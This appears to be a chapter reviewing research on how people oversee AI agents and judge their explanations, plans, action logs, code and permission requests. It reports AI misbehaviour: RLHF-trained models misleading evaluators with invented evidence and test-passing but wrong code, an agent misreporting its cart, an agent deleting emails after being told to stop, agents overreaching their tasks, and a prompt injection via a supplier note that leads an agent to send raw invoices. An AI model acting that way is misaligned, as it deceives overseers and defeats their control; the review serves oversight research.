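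Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that this can happen without anyone intending it. They gave 35 people three minutes per answer to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. They gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes per program to judge the model's code, and let them write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew which outputs came from before training and which came from after.

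Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors more convincing. Wen and colleagues tried two versions of the training on reading questions. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first version and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. After the first version, people misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than guessing. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9% after training.

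On the reading questions, the students used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (an average of 558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Overreliance rose sharply even though scrutiny, as far as these measures capture it, held steady. Telling the students to spend more time might have done little good if their tests still missed the errors.

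On the reading questions, the trained model argued more consistently and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that people found more believable. The programming results show that an error can also become more convincing as the work becomes less fluent. The training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues used as a stand-in for human approval after noticing that the students mostly relied on simple tests. The wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic, yet they often passed every test the students wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

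Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness instead of approval. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong, which supports the idea that the flawed approval signal caused the problem. The evidence on programs is weaker than the evidence on reading because it comes from ten students and was barely statistically significant. The models were also very small by current standards, so these percentages may not apply to today's agents. But the incentive doesn't depend on a model's size. A company that trained its agent on the approvals of busy operators would reward any mistakes those operators failed to catch.

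### Questioning models in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions and reply however they like. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok from two public collections. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model classified these replies by whether the user carried on with the answer, asked for support or confirmation, or disputed it. Users sought support or confirmation or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

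Biswas and Lin found no sign that confident wording made users question answers less often in general. They compared how often users questioned an answer with how often they accepted it by carrying on, adjusting for factors such as the topic, the model and the length of the answer. For confident answers, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 0.96 times what it was for other answers, a difference well within chance, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances was 1.08 times. Both ratios were also slightly higher for answers that expressed uncertainty, at 1.10 times for requests and 1.04 times for disputes.

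Many answers appealed to authority without giving users anything to check. About 31.9% appeared to refer to research, experts or reports, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that a third of those apparent references were misidentified, which would still leave about 16 references for every web address. The saved transcripts may also lack links that users saw. Users questioned answers with a web address considerably more, with ratios of 1.73 for requests and 1.86 for disputes. Li and Aral likewise found that users clicked more when answers had links.

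All of these figures are correlations. People may ask about contentious subjects when they are already inclined to argue, and a model may be more likely to cite sources on those subjects. A user who checked an answer in a search engine and then moved on counts as having accepted it. Biswas and Lin didn't establish which answers were right, so the extra disputes over confident answers could mean that users caught more errors or that they disputed more correct answers.

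The topic, purpose and stage of a conversation predicted questioning slightly better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted it well. Among longer conversations, Biswas and Lin identified the 10% with the most questioning. That group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a technical problem, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. This may be because users can often test a technical answer quickly. A user who runs the suggested code may see it fail within seconds, however confident the explanation was.

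## Whether explanations help operators catch errors

When operators can't test an agent's work by running it, they may have little besides the agent's explanation to judge it by. The explanation could expose a mistake if one of its steps is false or doesn't match the work. It could also make operators more willing to accept the work just because the agent gave a reason. Writers on persuasion often cite a 1978 experiment at a photocopier as evidence for the second possibility.

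### Empty reasons

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters approach 120 people about to use a copier in a New York university library and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

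| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for big ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree out of habit when a request comes with a reason, and start to think about the reason once agreeing takes some effort. An operator with the same habit might approve a minor change because it comes with an explanation, even an empty one.

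The evidence for this habit is thin. The result for small favours depends on the responses of just five people. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) puts the effect of the empty reason on small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The difference between small and big favours is also 33 points, but its standard error is 19, so it could easily be chance. Retellings often leave out the big favours.

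Folkes ran further copier studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and did not reproduce the original result. People agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they seem to have been paying attention to the reason. This was only a partial replication because Folkes used different wording from the original. According to Gelman, Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

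Experiments with computer advice are just as divided. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a program that recommends food. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, but the study had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds were equivalent. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible explanation that didn't reflect how it had reached its answer.

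People therefore don't accept advice just because it comes with something that looks like a reason. Whether a good explanation helps them catch errors is a separate question, which can only be tested with advice that is sometimes wrong.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

By 2021, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. An explanation could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often.

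Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the phrases that favoured the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument adapted from a test preparation book or, for wrong options, written by the researchers.

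The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but explanations did not measurably improve it further. On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

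Book reviews were an exception, where explanations of the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews. Participants learned the right answer after every question, and one wrote that they had stopped taking the AI's advice after it led them to two wrong answers. If Bansal and colleagues are right, how much an explanation persuades people depends partly on how obvious the errors are and how soon people find out about them.

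Only 2% of the people who answered logic questions mentioned in their written comments that they used the explanations to check the AI. On beer reviews, 53% of people found explanations written by the researchers useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but the accuracy of people's decisions did not differ significantly.

Later evidence is only slightly more encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, so people made more appropriate decisions overall. But the explanations did not make them any better at correcting wrong advice.

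One reason for the poor results may be that a language model can argue for almost anything. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models asked to explain a wrong answer often made it look correct, for example by reframing the question or presenting only the details that supported the answer. People who judged the explanations often disagreed with one another, so it is unclear how convincing the explanations were. But operators also have to judge explanations of wrong answers whenever an agent makes a mistake and then explains its work.

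### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results on two kinds of task. The first two studies used visual puzzles with eight options for the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The third used LSAT questions with four options.

In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which seems to have made them surer of their answers without making the answers better. But the explanation always came last, so a third look at the puzzle might have raised their confidence anyway. They had also answered twice by then, and may have been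 reluctant to change an answer they had just settled on.

The second study split people into five groups to solve ten puzzles, each with eight options. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected it, or with the probability the AI gave to each option. The AI was wrong on four of the puzzles. On those, people with written explanations reached the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people with probabilities.

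This difference narrowly missed significance (p = .055). More seriously, the written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network that took the puzzle images as input. Cohen and colleagues also chose a separate set of ten puzzles for each group to keep accuracy equal. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot, or its puzzles easier to solve. No kind of help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

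The probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate it would have been to use the AI's answer whenever its top probability exceeded the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule was more accurate than any of the groups. They applied it after the fact to the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, so nobody has yet worked under such a rule in this setting.

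On the logic questions, people did best when they saw ChatGPT-5's written explanations. ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw its explanations answered 72.5% correctly, including 47.5% of those it got wrong, which implies that they were right on about 89% of those it got right. No other group scored above 60%, whether people saw ChatGPT-5's answer alone, its probabilities or explanations by experts. The probabilities were little use here because ChatGPT-5 often gave an answer a probability close to 100% whether or not it was right.

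The accuracy advantage over each of the other groups was large and unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001), though the groups were small. The evidence on recovery is less clear because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. People also rated ChatGPT-5's explanations clearer than the experts' but did not report significantly more trust, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the biggest improvement in the three studies.

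Cohen and colleagues first published the paper in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*, named for the finding that explanations can increase confidence and reliance without improving results. That finding held for the visual puzzles but not for the logic questions. The revised paper has a new title, with the subtitle *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, and concludes that the value of each kind of help depends on the task. The change was justified because the case for a general paradox had rested mainly on 27 people and a comparison between different models.

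### The cost of checking

Someone designing a review needs to know which features of a task determine whether explanations help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain by it, though not necessarily consciously. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

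In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever it was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size alone. In the second study, people received the route as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. The directions contained the same information as the highlighting but worked no better than no explanation.

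The third study made errors even easier to see by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Johnson's experiment on diagnoses found that higher stakes had the opposite effect, but it had far fewer participants. In the fifth study, participants could give up pay in exchange for an explanation. They gave up more pay for explanations in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighting than for written directions.

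The same reasoning applies when a programmer decides whether to spend time checking an agent's change. Suppose the change has a 10% chance of being wrong, a missed error takes 400 minutes to fix later, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves 10% × 400 × 80% = 32 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that.

| Change | Explanation | Minutes to check | Worth checking? | Wrong changes accepted |
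|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | None | 60 | No | 100% |
| Long | General account of the reasoning | 63 | No | 100% |
| Long | Marks each relevant line and supplies a test | 10 | Yes | 20% |
| Short | None | 8 | Yes | 20% |
| Short | Marks each relevant line and supplies a test | 4 | Yes | 20% |

The general account takes three minutes to read and leaves the programmer with as much code to check as before. The marked lines and the test make a long change worth checking, which cuts overreliance from 100% to 20%. They also save time on the short change, but prevent no extra errors there because the programmer would have checked it anyway. The same pattern appeared in the mazes. Higher stakes also justify more checking. If an undetected error wasted 1,000 minutes, checking would save 80 minutes on average, so even the 60-minute check would be worthwhile.

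A persuasive explanation could also undo its own benefit. In the same calculation, suppose the explanation with the marked lines is so well written that the programmer puts the chance of an error at 2% when it is really 10%. Checking then seems to save only 6.4 minutes, so the programmer skips the ten-minute check and accepts every wrong change.

The maze studies can't show how these two effects balance in practice, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately minimized influences on trust. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", reminded people that they could reject them, and did not tell them how accurate the AI was. They also gave every wrong answer a visible flaw, such as a line through a wall. An agent that has misunderstood a refund policy may write an explanation in which every step follows from the last and no flaw is visible.

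### What an operator can verify

A check can be easy to do and still provide little evidence that an answer is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares a maze to the kind of mathematical problem whose solution is hard to find but quick to confirm. The AI does the slow search, and the person only has to check the result.

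Whether an explanation helps someone check an AI's answer depends on the question as well as on the format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlighted words are enough to confirm the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. In that case the AI hasn't saved the reader the work it was supposed to save.

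Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They counted a result as a success only if people and the AI together did better than either alone. All five results where the explanation allowed verification were successes, and 21 of the other 24 were not. The remaining three were successes, but people had done just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Two of those three came from Bansal and colleagues.

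The count is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations were verifiable, which could have influenced how they classified borderline cases. Many of the failures also came from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where even a perfect explanation would not let anyone verify the answer at the time. An explanation might also help people catch more errors without meeting such a strict standard.

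The two accounts overlap, but the cost-benefit model is about whether an operator will bother to check, while the verifiability argument is about how much the operator will know after checking. If the route shown through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way to that exit. Fok and Weld also describe a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. They predict that showing the shortest route to one exit would not help people enough, but that showing the shortest route to each of the three would.

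The same problem can arise with the refund code. Suppose two parts of the program use the rounding rule and the agent corrected only one. Its explanation points to the corrected line, and the programmer confirms in a minute that the line is right. Everything in the explanation is true and easy to check, but the change is still wrong. To verify the change, the programmer would need a list of every place that uses the rule and a way to know the list was complete.

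Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. The agent may have found the rounding error by trial and error and then written a tidy justification. That justification is good enough if the programmer can use it to confirm the fix. An accurate account of the agent's false starts might be less useful for that decision, though it could help a developer improve the agent.

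### Applying the two accounts to both tasks

Both accounts fit the results on visual puzzles. In a written explanation, the proposed rule might be that the number of triangles rises by one along each row. To use the explanation, people have to find and count the triangles, then test the rule against eight options, which may be about as much work as solving the puzzle. Written directions in the mazes had the same drawback. Cohen and colleagues give a similar reason, that people must translate words into spatial relations while holding both in memory.

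A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so a person can compare them directly. If the explanation is that an option contradicts the second sentence of the passage, the person can reread that sentence. This makes checking easier, which may be why people recovered from nearly half of ChatGPT-5's errors.

But a shared format can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also explained LSAT questions in words and found no benefit. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations for their expert group, which did worse than the group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations. The two sets of explanations differed in content, which may matter. Bansal and colleagues had written an argument in favour of each wrong option. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each option and how it related to the question, which could bring out an option's weaknesses as well as its strengths.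 Someone who doubted the AI's choice could then compare it with the alternatives, as Palod and colleagues' participants could when they saw arguments for and against an answer.

On the visual puzzles, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained only the option it selected as best. The two tasks therefore differed in the model, the number of options explained, and whether the problem was visual or verbal. Any of these could have caused the difference in results.

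The recovery rates are also hard to compare because the tasks have different numbers of answer options. After rejecting a wrong answer, a person has seven options left on a visual puzzle and three on a logic question, so a random guess would be right 14% of the time on the puzzle and 33% of the time on the logic question. This difference could account for part of the gap between 16.2% and 47.5%, even if people were equally good at noticing that the AI was wrong.

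A fairer test would use one model for both tasks, have it explain either every option or only its own choice, and give every group the same questions. It would also measure how long people need to confirm or refute an answer with each kind of explanation. If the two accounts are right, that time should be a better predictor of how many errors people catch than the kind of task is.

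## Reviewing an agent's plans, action records and finished work

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged one answer at a time. An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and the error may lie in a choice that nobody thought to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, which only three people noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

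Unlike a single answer, a long task produces a long record, so operators rely on summaries that the agent itself writes. In a pizza order from the same study, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Some actions also can't be undone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how an agent began deleting emails from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and kept going when she told it to stop.

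Operators can step in before, during or after an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agent while it worked.

### Plans

A plan is short, and the operator sees it before the agent has done any harm. The developers in the interviews used planning to split large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, which makes later checking easier.

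*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge when to trust an agent. The 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, while others had to accept it. Separately, some approved or corrected each action, while others let the agent carry out the plan alone. Three of the six plans were imperfect.

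Such flaws could be hard to see. The agent turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, so a step such as "look up the card's debt and pay it" would read well, but the agent could leave out one of the two actions.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted a plan to lead to a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair imperfect plans and fix errors, which could improve the results, but it didn't improve their calibration. It also took more mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

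He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. The results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody was shown the same flaws in a clumsily written plan. The trust measure also combines too much trust with too little, and it counted trusting a plan that lacked one detail as a mistake, even if the person could supply that detail a minute later. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the flaws in today's plans are probably rarer and may be subtler.

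A plan can keep influencing the operator after the work is finished. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judged the code partly by how good the plan looked, which makes the plan a credibility cue. In the refund example, "correct the rounding rule everywhere it is used" would still be an excellent plan if the agent corrected the rule in only one of the two places.

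### Action records

An operator who reads the record of the agent's actions should be able to see where the agent departed from the plan. Participants in the aquarium study found the text and screenshots verbose and repetitive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on oversight, 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.

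Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three shorter displays in a second study, again with 12 people. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements that marked the ones the agent had met and stated the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers as wrong in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the list. But each display came with different questions, which may account for the gap. People also took longest with the list, almost nine minutes per answer on average.

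When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". Others pointed out that the display showed evidence for each claim. An agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still misread one of them, and a flowchart would show only the visits. But reviewing the process also helped people find some real errors, when they noticed a missing step.

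For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record and linked each item to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half wrong, using the original record for four and the new display for four. The counts in this table are inferred from the reported percentages and averages.

| | Original record | New display |
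|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. The new display had no meaningful effect on accuracy (g = 0.18), and the slight gain came entirely from right answers. Confidence rose more (g = 0.56), and it rose most when people accepted a wrong answer (g = 0.85). People who found an error did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

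With the original record, people were less confident in their wrong acceptances than in their right ones, so their doubt gave them some reason to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The check marks may be partly responsible, because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record claimed it was, even when the claim was false.

These are very small samples. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a large improvement is possible, and the interval for overall confidence runs from −1.19 to 2.51. The largest effect comes from comparing 11 wrong acceptances with 11 others, and its interval starts at about zero. All the participants also worked for a large technology company. The study is a good reason to measure confidence and accuracy separately when testing a display, but it can't establish how much false confidence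 a display like this one creates.

### Finished work

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews discussed reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They also had to start the review again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the fault.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review finished code. The 36 participants had at least basic Python skills and received six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the task's supplied checks missed in two, and had a defect that made those checks fail in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

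Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second, while their average confidence barely changed. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions did, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

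People readily noticed the visible failures, but the design made those very hard to miss. A comment beside the failed check described the problem, and nobody could move on until the checks passed. The contrast shows how much people rely on external warnings, but provides little evidence about their own vigilance.

One of the tasks closely resembles the refund example. The code had to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a test of that kind in the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

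- in 65, they did some checking beyond the required checks
- in 40, they checked something specific to the task's requirements
- in 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect
- in 30, they recognised the defect
- in 26, they fixed it (and in two more tasks they fixed it by another route)

The biggest loss came from checks that could not have found the fault. In another five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't see what it meant, much as in Manzey and colleagues' space capsule experiment. Participants did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, so the improvement in the second round seems to have come from better checks, which would not have shown up in a log that only counts tests.

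The time people spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the difference was time spent on the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because only six people contributed to the second figure.

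The 39% success rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers planted the defects and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, yet the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. Everyone used the same agent, so the study can't show whether the agent's wording made people overconfident. Passing checks and code that looks complete may be enough to cause overconfidence.

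Operators could ask the agent for more checks, but they would then have to judge those checks. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true at a given point in a program. The programmers correctly judged 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. If those were simple yes-or-no verdicts, they imply a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, meaning the programmers were weak at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

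Relying on an agent may also leave people less able to review its next change. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group did better on the game but then scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, although the agent had shown them every edit and summarised its work. When both groups had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did little better than the chatbot group.

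Among the agent users, those who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, and those who let edits through by typing the next prompt answered 62%. These groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the first group also knew more about web programming beforehand. Even the first group scored below the chatbot group's average. Balepur and colleagues measured understanding, not error detection, so the effect on later reviews is an inference. Their students knew that they understood less and still preferred the agent. Operators can apparently know that they don't understand the code and still feel sure that it works, as many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did.

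### Permission requests

A review of finished work comes too late to stop a payment or a file deletion, so many agents ask permission first. Yan compared three ways of handling these requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks (overreach), for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

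One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. A third group of 35 wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

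People who decided case by case blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with model review blocked 53.9%, and those who had written their own policy blocked 39.6%. After adjustment, the policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the policy and model-review groups was 14.5 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the policy group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

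The policies were weak mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules sent the decision back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 on request, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The policy group approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the case-by-case group.

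That comparison of approvals isn't quite fair, since policy users who chose "never" didn't see the request. But the overall blocking rate includes those automatic refusals and was still lower. The number of requests can't explain the result either, because the policy group had fewer, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. Perhaps people assumed that their rules had already screened the requests that reached them. Yan's experiment can't test that idea, and participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements.

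Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the case-by-case group, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many users would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend. In the policy group, people approved 24 of 56 requests for overreach that they themselves had earlier said the agent should never carry out.

### Why people approve too much

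Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if the other 7% were harmful. When users do approve harmful requests, inflated trust is only one of several possible reasons.

One problem is that the request for approval doesn't show what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent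 made the file.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each group of 20 saw a different version of the requests. The d′ and c values are calculated from the pooled approval rates.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 |
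| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 |

People became stricter with each version, but they also became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Those who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, which left little time for fatigue or habit to build up. Real users might approve fewer, because the first two versions left out the user's instruction, which a real user might remember. The effect of the last step, from the log to the combined consequence, is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate a drop of 7.9 points, with an interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8, and they did not preregister the analysis.

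The evidence here on fatigue, habit and time pressure is mostly self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee stopped worrying once the requests began to look alike. Another, describing a delivery due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything". But more than three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when the request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and one interviewee kept backups so that the agent's mistakes could be undone.

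In the same survey, 57.0% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, based on experience or reputation. The question doesn't separate experience from reputation, and the survey doesn't show whether these people approved more harmful requests than others did.

None of these studies varied the maker's name or the wording of a request while keeping the action the same, so they don't show how much excess approval comes from inflated trust. Each explanation for the excess approval predicts a different result in a test where some requests are harmful.

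| Possible cause | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated trust | The maker's name or the tone of the request | People approve more harmful requests under the famous name or the confident tone |
| Fatigue | How many requests come first | Harmful approvals rise during a session and fall after a break |
| Habit | How closely a request resembles earlier ones | People approve familiar-looking harmful requests even when rested |
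| Time pressure | The deadline | Harmful approvals rise as the deadline gets tighter |
| Hidden consequences | How much of the history the request shows | Rested people with plenty of time approve fewer harmful requests when they see more |

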